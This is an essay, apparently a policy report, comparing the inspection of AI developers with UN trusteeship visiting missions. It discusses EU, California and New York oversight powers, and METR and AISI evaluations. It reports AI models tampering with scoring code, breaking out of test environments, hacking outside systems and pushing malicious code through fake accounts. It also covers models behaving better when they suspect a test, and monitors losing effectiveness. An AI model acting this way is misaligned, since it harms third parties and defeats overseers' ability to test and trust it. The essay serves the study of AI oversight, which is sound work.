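The European Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations for it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests. A developer can object in writing but cannot veto an expert. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the developer proves beyond doubt that the person does not qualify.

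These rules are stricter than the Trusteeship Council's, which let governments nominate the inspectors. They could also exclude some of the most experienced people, because almost anyone who has tested an unreleased model has signed a contract with its developer, if only a confidentiality agreement. But the Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint these people, much as the Council used former governors.

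The European Commission can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission says the experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and that most work in universities. Besides giving advice, the panel can alert the AI Office to a risk, which can prompt an evaluation. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

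The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is many more than any visiting mission had, but a mission inspected a few territories a year, while the AI Office has already questioned more than 30 companies. The office will probably have to choose a few models to test closely and rely on documents for the rest.

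Developers might also influence their inspectors through money. New York will charge large developers a share of its new office's running costs, but this gives them little leverage, because the payment is compulsory and a strict office costs them no more than a lenient one. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It still depends on developers, because it cannot test an unreleased model without their goodwill.

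### What each level of access can reveal

Inspectors who can see only a model's answers are roughly like a visiting mission that never left the main road. The table lists four levels of access and the Commission's power to obtain each.

| Level of access | What it can reveal | The Commission's power |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the model performs on tasks the inspector sets | Article 92 |
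| Model internals | Abilities that the model's refusals conceal, and how it reaches its answers | Article 92, including code and weights |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded, and what went wrong on the way | Article 91, as information needed to check compliance |
| Staff interviews | Who decided what, and which warnings managers overruled | No express power to require them |

An inspector who can only query a model sends it questions or tasks and reads the output. This can prove that the model can do something dangerous, such as write a working cyberattack, but it is much worse at proving that the model can't. The model may have refused because of its safety training, or the inspector may have given it poor tools or too little time. The inspector also has to trust that the version tested is the one the developer will release.

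An inspector who has the model's weights can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests, then measure what it can do. The inspector can also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, although the methods are still imperfect. Access to the model's reasoning, the text it produces before answering, is a level of access between querying the model and examining its internals. The reasoning often shows why a model failed, for instance because it misread the task or decided not to try.

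Inspectors can use training records to answer questions that they cannot settle by testing the finished model. A high score means little if the training data contained the inspectors' test questions. If the developer punished the model for writing down bad intentions, their absence from its written reasoning is weak evidence that it has none. Records could also show that an earlier version tried to escape its test environment.

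Under the regulation, the Commission may request access to everything a developer's own employees can reach, including weights, source code and the computers that run the model. It may also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the inspectors do, which keeps the developer from seeing the tests and training its next model to pass them. The 1952 mission to West Africa had no such privacy, because its liaison officers knew the whole programme.

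Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives the Commission an express right to enter an office or to make an employee answer questions. The Commission can ask for a structured dialogue about internal tests and safeguards, but the developer would presumably choose who spoke. The Trusteeship Council's missions, by contrast, found it easier to meet people than to see files.

### Models that nobody outside the company uses

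The EU's powers are least certain over powerful models that developers have not released. A developer may use such a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers argue this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's powers. When asked about the OpenAI incidents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. His answer does not settle whether the exemption applies.

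The lawyers have a good textual argument if the model was still in development and nobody outside the company could use it. The Commission can reasonably reply that a developer with models already on the EU market has to manage their risks, and that how it contains its models in tests is evidence of how well it does so. This reply is weaker for a company that keeps its strongest model entirely to itself.

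California deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York has a similar rule, but the state office must agree to any schedule other than every three months, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

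The states therefore receive only a developer's summary of its own assessment. Neither law gives officials the power to test the model if they doubt the summary. Both states also keep the summaries confidential. An earlier version of California's bill would have made developers publish the assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

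### Employees who speak to inspectors

Employees may know that a company skipped a test or ignored a warning, but risk their jobs by saying so. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

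The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer with other duties who happens to find a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the bill. Covered employees are protected only when they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A report to METR or to the AI Office in Brussels would not qualify.

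Luskin (2025) criticised the protections overall but credited the law with giving employees a secure channel and making companies tell them their rights. The EU's AI Office has opened its own confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. This helps the Commission find out what happened, but it would not by itself stop a company in San Francisco from dismissing the person who used the channel. DWT's summary of the New York act lists no protection for employees.

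Informants can also be exposed without anyone breaking confidentiality rules, as the visiting missions' petitioners could be. If only four people ran a particular test and a regulator asks the developer about it, the developer can narrow its search for the informant to those four.

### Two evaluations by METR

METR tested two generations of OpenAI's models in 2025, about four months apart. Its terms of access changed considerably between the two evaluations, even though the developer was the same.

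| | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | About three weeks | About four weeks |
| Version | Earlier versions of both models | GPT-5 before its release |
| Internal material | Limited background information | The model's reasoning, and answers to questions about its training |
| Approval of METR's text | METR did not need OpenAI's approval | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it |
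| Published | METR's own report | METR's own report |

In the April evaluation, METR gave the models software and research tasks and compared their success with the time skilled people needed. It published its finding that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of its attempts, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work, even though this was bad publicity for a new product. METR also warned that testing a model shortly before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

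METR received much more information about GPT-5. It could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions meant to reveal any reasons to distrust the results, such as training that might have made the reasoning misleading. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR had examined, which included sabotaging its developer and greatly speeding up AI research.

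That conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's answers, which METR could not independently check. OpenAI also required the right to approve the report because METR had received confidential information. METR disclosed this condition and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. There is no sign that OpenAI removed anything awkward, but a reader could not tell from the report if it had.

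A developer has a fair reason to check that a report does not reveal its secrets, but a right to approve the whole text also gives it control over the conclusions. A narrower agreement could let the developer remove specific confidential facts while the evaluator kept control of the findings and marked each cut, so that readers would know where to be suspicious.

A tester with three or four weeks has close to the time a visiting mission spent in a large territory, and may similarly find it too short. METR's longer tasks take skilled people hours, and someone has to read the failed attempts to find out whether the model lacked the ability or had a faulty tool. A tester with little time will do fewer of these checks.

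### What the public gets to read

Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations, whereas the UN published its missions' reports. Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings. The regulation calls these responses "observations", the same word the Trusteeship Council used, but does not require the Commission to publish them with the findings. The Commission and any expert it appoints must keep business secrets confidential.

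Under American state laws, developers do most of the publishing themselves. When a large developer in California releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It may cut trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must describe the cuts where it can and keep the full text for five years. From 2027 the state will also publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names, so readers will be able to see whether serious incidents are increasing but perhaps not which companies were involved.

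Outsiders may learn of an incident only because the developer chose to announce it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business-news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the incident, but a regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure will hear least from the companies that most need oversight.

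### What happens after a bad finding

A visiting mission could only make recommendations, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, in Regnier's words. If a breach seems likely and the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

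The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California or New York. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum would be €600 million. California's is $1 million per violation, after lawmakers cut it from $10 million, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A large developer could easily afford the American fines, so the publicity of a lawsuit may matter more to it than the money.

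Even a recall, which can stop European customers from using a model, does little about copies that people have already downloaded or about a model that was never on the market. The two incidents that most worried the Commission in 2026 happened during testing, when there were no customers to protect.

The voluntary institutes and METR cannot impose sanctions themselves. They can report their findings to the developer and hope it fixes the problem before release, or they can publish the findings if their agreement allows. A developer may well listen, as New Zealand did in Western Samoa, since it presumably also does not want its model to help with a cyberattack.

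### Proposals for audits and international inspection

Auditors would examine the company as well as the model, to check whether a developer does what it promises in its safety framework. In September 2026 California passed two laws to prepare for this. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

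Reports differ on whether these laws require audits. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that they do. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for organisations that "can assess" AI systems, and Xinhua's account also concerns who may audit. On that description, California has regulated auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. This order is sensible if the state later requires audits, since compulsory audits without qualified auditors would produce many worthless certificates.

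The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms. The comparison is useful partly because of accounting's failures. A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce the problem by assigning auditors or by making companies change auditors regularly.

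Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, launched the American institute AVERI in January 2026. It has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The lowest resembles today's short tests with limited access. The highest would be strong enough to support a treaty between states that did not trust each other. Stating the level would stop a developer from presenting a week of queries as a full audit.

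In an open letter in November, which Uuk summarises, several European groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to make greater use of their existing powers. They called for evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depended on developers' own statements, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This fits the record so far, since the Commission has asked many questions but has not yet reported testing any of the answers.

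Objections to closer inspection usually concern secrets, security and cost. Inspectors can be bound to confidentiality, as the EU's experts are, so trade secrets are a stronger argument against publishing a report than against letting inspectors in. The security objection is harder to answer, because every extra person with access to the weights gives thieves another way to get them, and a stolen model cannot be recalled. Inspectors could reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers, but they would then depend on their host's equipment, as the missions depended on government cars.

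The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws, arguing that a separate state system would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing. Its concern about duplication is reasonable, since a developer could end up answering the same questions for California, New York and the European Union. It is less persuasive as a reason to wait, because nobody knows when the common standards will arrive. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. A company with revenue above $500 million would probably care less about the price of an audit than about the time its engineers spent on it.

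The open letter also backed Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators and has no inspectors of its own. A board on that model could help the AI Office and CAISI accept each other's results, and governments would have to agree to much less than they would for an inspectorate with a right to enter, like those for nuclear material or chemical weapons.

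The EU is also pressing for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, though Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has said talks with the American Congress will take time. The security objection would be hardest to answer if the inspectors were international. An American developer and its government would have more reason to keep a Chinese inspector away from a model's weights than colonial governments had to keep Soviet members off the visiting missions, because the inspector could leave with a copy of the weights.

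## Whether a trust territory is a fair comparison for an AI developer

Most outsiders examine AI developers much as the visiting missions examined trust territories, for a few weeks and on terms the host has accepted. The missions' record might therefore help predict what these inspectors will miss. Nobody appears to have published this argument, so it has to stand on its premises:

1. An administering authority held power over people who had not chosen it, and so does an AI developer.
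2. Both control most of the evidence about their own conduct.
3. Short visits by consent left gaps in what inspectors learned about trust territories.
4. So short visits by consent will leave gaps in what inspectors learn about AI developers.

The claim about power is a reason to inspect a developer, but it adds little to the prediction. An organization can control the evidence about itself without governing anyone, as a restaurant does with its kitchen. The prediction depends on whether the causes of the missions' gaps are also present at an AI developer.

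### Power over people who did not choose it

On one view, an AI developer is more like a car maker than a colonial government. Britain could tax a farmer in Tanganyika, try him in its courts and sentence him to corporal punishment, and a developer can do none of this. Its customers chose the product and can stop paying, and many of the other people it affects have governments that could regulate it.

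But some of the people harmed in 2026 were not customers. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several cases. OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, and Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of another company's test environment and hacked several firms.

Another case came from an inspection in July, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

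That developer had not agreed to take part. But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking, so the inspector shared responsibility for the harm.

Harming strangers is also different from governing them. A chemical factory can poison a river without ruling the people downstream. The premise is true only in the weaker sense that a developer can impose risks on people who never chose it, which is enough to justify inspection.

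### Who holds the evidence

More people check a released AI model than checked the work of any district officer in Togoland. Millions of people use released models, and researchers with no connection to the developer can test them. Independent researchers discovered the attack on RubyGems, according to O'Keefe and Winter.

But the public can test only the finished product. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, something no customer could observe. METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

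Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew roughly what was missing but could not judge the conclusion for themselves. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen everything were unsure how to interpret much of it.

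So the premise is sound for what happens inside a developer and much weaker for the behaviour of models it has released.

### What caused the missions' gaps

The missions might have missed just as much if their visits had been longer and had not required anyone's consent. They worked in towns without electric light and in languages their members did not speak, and they received more letters than they could read. The 1947 mission to Western Samoa had eight weeks, a small population and a willing host, but its members still could not agree on how many Samoans opposed immediate self-government. There is no good comparison to test this against, because the Council never sent a team for a year or without notice.

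But the evidence that short visits caused gaps is good. The 1952 mission to West Africa reported that its timetable kept it from examining most letters until it had left the territory they came from.

There is less evidence about consent. Britain and France tried to delay that mission, but it arrived in August, earlier than they wanted. The need for consent may have done more harm by discouraging the Council from proposing some visits at all, which would have left little trace in the records.

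### A witness that the developer trained

The missions learned much of what they knew from inhabitants, who might have been mistaken or coached but knew things that officials would not volunteer. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the employees. Inspectors can also question the model for as long as they like, but its answers are uncertain evidence of how it will behave.

After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI re-created the test in simulation and asked Mythos 5 about its situation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.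 An inspector who had only interviewed the model would have misjudged its conduct, because it answered correctly when asked.

People, like models, say one thing and do another, but the developer trained the model that inspectors question. France could frighten or pay a chief, but it could not adjust how he formed his answers. A developer can change what a model tends to say about itself, and may do so by accident while training it for something else.

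Inspecting a model also has some advantages over interviewing a territory's inhabitants. Inspectors can ask a model the same question many times in different words, and it doesn't risk arrest by answering. If they can see its internal activity, they can compare that with its answers. They should treat those answers more like instrument readings than testimony, and check them against known cases before relying on them.

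### The duty to hand over power

The comparison fails most clearly on the duties of those being inspected. Administering authorities had accepted a duty under Article 76 of the UN Charter to prepare their territories for self-government, and a mission could check whether they were meeting it, for example by counting the Africans in senior government posts. That duty ended, along with UN supervision, when a territory became independent.

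Developers have accepted nothing similar. California requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the EU requires developers to keep documents and manage serious risks. These laws oblige developers to avoid disasters and disclose information, but not to give up control of their models or hand anything over to the public.

Some developers have used the language of trusteeship. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. But OpenAI wrote that promise itself, and the charter gave no outsider a right to come in and check whether the company kept it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. That is a useful standard for inspecting the model, but it doesn't define Anthropic's own obligations to anyone.

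An inspector in California therefore has to judge a developer largely by a standard the developer wrote. It is as if Britain had written its own Article 76 for Tanganyika and could revise it. Inspectors may avoid a quarrel like the one over Tanganyika's timetable, but only because nobody has agreed on a goal for developers.

### What disclosure can give away

The UN could publish a mission's report on schools and land with little danger to anyone except the petitioners it named. But publishing a full report on an AI developer might help a rival copy a method or a criminal plan a cyberattack.

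Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A company might give that reason because it feared a dangerous race or because it only wanted to protect its lead, and readers cannot tell which motive mattered more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, called the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and praised OpenAI for publishing more about how its staff use AI. He has a point about the harm to the public, but the comparison with OpenAI does not show that everything Anthropic removed was safe to publish.

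Inspecting a model can also be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its testing. A visiting mission might expose a petitioner to reprisals, but its members did not handle anything that could attack people in other countries.

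### Examining the same event twice

AI inspectors can often come close to replaying a past event, because they can copy a model, run it again and reread the logs. The 1952 mission had no similar way to check whether the police had beaten anyone on the morning it landed in Lomé.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its own records of hacking tests, about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which the models had broken into outside systems. In August, while gathering files to share with METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and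 found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is the difference from a trust territory that most favours AI inspectors. A mission that overlooked something usually had to leave it for the next team, three years later, when the witnesses might have moved or died, whereas Anthropic corrected its mistake within weeks.

But Anthropic was searching its own files, using its own model to read them. It found the missing transcripts only because an outsider was about to receive them, so it had controlled this evidence without knowing what was in it. An inspector can reread logs only if the developer has kept them and will share them. A replay may also differ from the original event. AISI's simulations, for instance, involved no real software developer.

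### Ten doublings between visits

A mission's report went out of date between visits, and a report on an AI developer would probably do so faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) found that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. The missions returned to each region roughly every 36 months. If the doubling continued at that rate, time horizons would double about 10 times between visits, growing roughly a thousandfold.

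A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

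The thousandfold figure depends heavily on the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found one of about seven months for the period since 2019.

| Time between inspections | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
| 36 months | 1,024 times | 35 times |

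*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. That is reassuring about the trend, but even a small error matters over three years. A doubling time 10% longer than 3.6 months would lower the factor of 1,024 to about 550, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 2,200.

The best public models in November 2026 had horizons of up to 27 hours. A thousand times that would be about 14 years of full-time work, and nobody could time a sample of people on tasks of that length. The calculation is therefore an illustration of how far a three-year cycle could fall behind, not a forecast.

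A thousandfold longer time horizon would not mean a thousandfold greater risk either. Even the difficulty of multiplying the horizon by a given factor depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that AI capability has no scale like a thermometer's, on which each step means the same amount of improvement.

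METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and, in the main set, automatic scoring. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam compared horizons at 80% success and put the benchmark figure for early September at 26.7 hours. He found this was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work inside the company, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. The exact ratio deserves little trust, because Naam reconstructed the benchmark figure from a different index and OpenAI's staff may give models some impossible tasks. But it is believable that horizons are shorter on real work, because METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks.

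Risk depends on many other things, including what a model is connected to, who is using it and which safeguards are on. It may also rise in jumps. The doubling that first lets a model complete a whole cyberattack could matter more than several later doublings.

Less frequent visits made more sense for trust territories than for AI developers, though even in the territories they could miss a great deal. The Tanganyika African National Union (TANU) had barely formed when the 1954 mission heard its views, and the next mission did not arrive until 1957.

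### A prepared village and a suspected test

A district officer who knew that a mission was coming could have a hospital repainted before it arrived. The nearest thing in AI is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

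The 96% figure is easy to misread because a model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it, or believe it and behave as usual. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" to mean behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

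*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did measure a change in behaviour, in a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one very obvious cue, and peralice calls it tentative. It is still the closest match to a prepared village, because Fable 5.2 behaved much better when it had notice of an inspection.

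AI inspectors can run the same model with and without the warning and compare the results, whereas no mission could visit the same hospital on the same day both announced and unannounced. Inspectors have a harder time removing a suspicion that the model forms by itself. For example, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum.

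The comparison with a village fails because somebody had to prepare a village for a visit, whereas a model can work out that it is being inspected from the inspectors' own mistakes, such as files that contradict one another. Inspectors can therefore see unusually good behaviour even if the developer is completely honest.

A village that had prepared for a visiting mission would also look better than usual, whereas a model that suspects a test may behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. This is sensible, because a model that makes that mistake in a test could make it again after deployment.

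### Which gaps to expect at a developer

An AI tester can do far more in three weeks than a four-person mission could in New Guinea. METR gives a model six attempts at each task, for about 1,000 runs. These could in theory be finished in about a day, but the process takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated. Testers spend less time travelling than the missions did, but they still need time to interpret the results.

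Some of the missions' gaps should therefore carry over to AI developers more than others. Many came from bad roads, unfamiliar languages and events that nobody could replay, which matter much less at a developer. The gaps that came from relying on the host for files, dates and explanations are likely to recur wherever the developer controls the same things. If a model recognises a test, that adds a gap the missions did not have, since a hospital could not itself notice that it was being inspected.

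The comparison also covers only part of AI oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A visiting mission audited a territory and sometimes investigated an incident, but it left nobody behind to monitor the territory. An AI inspector could leave a monitor running between visits, although Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.
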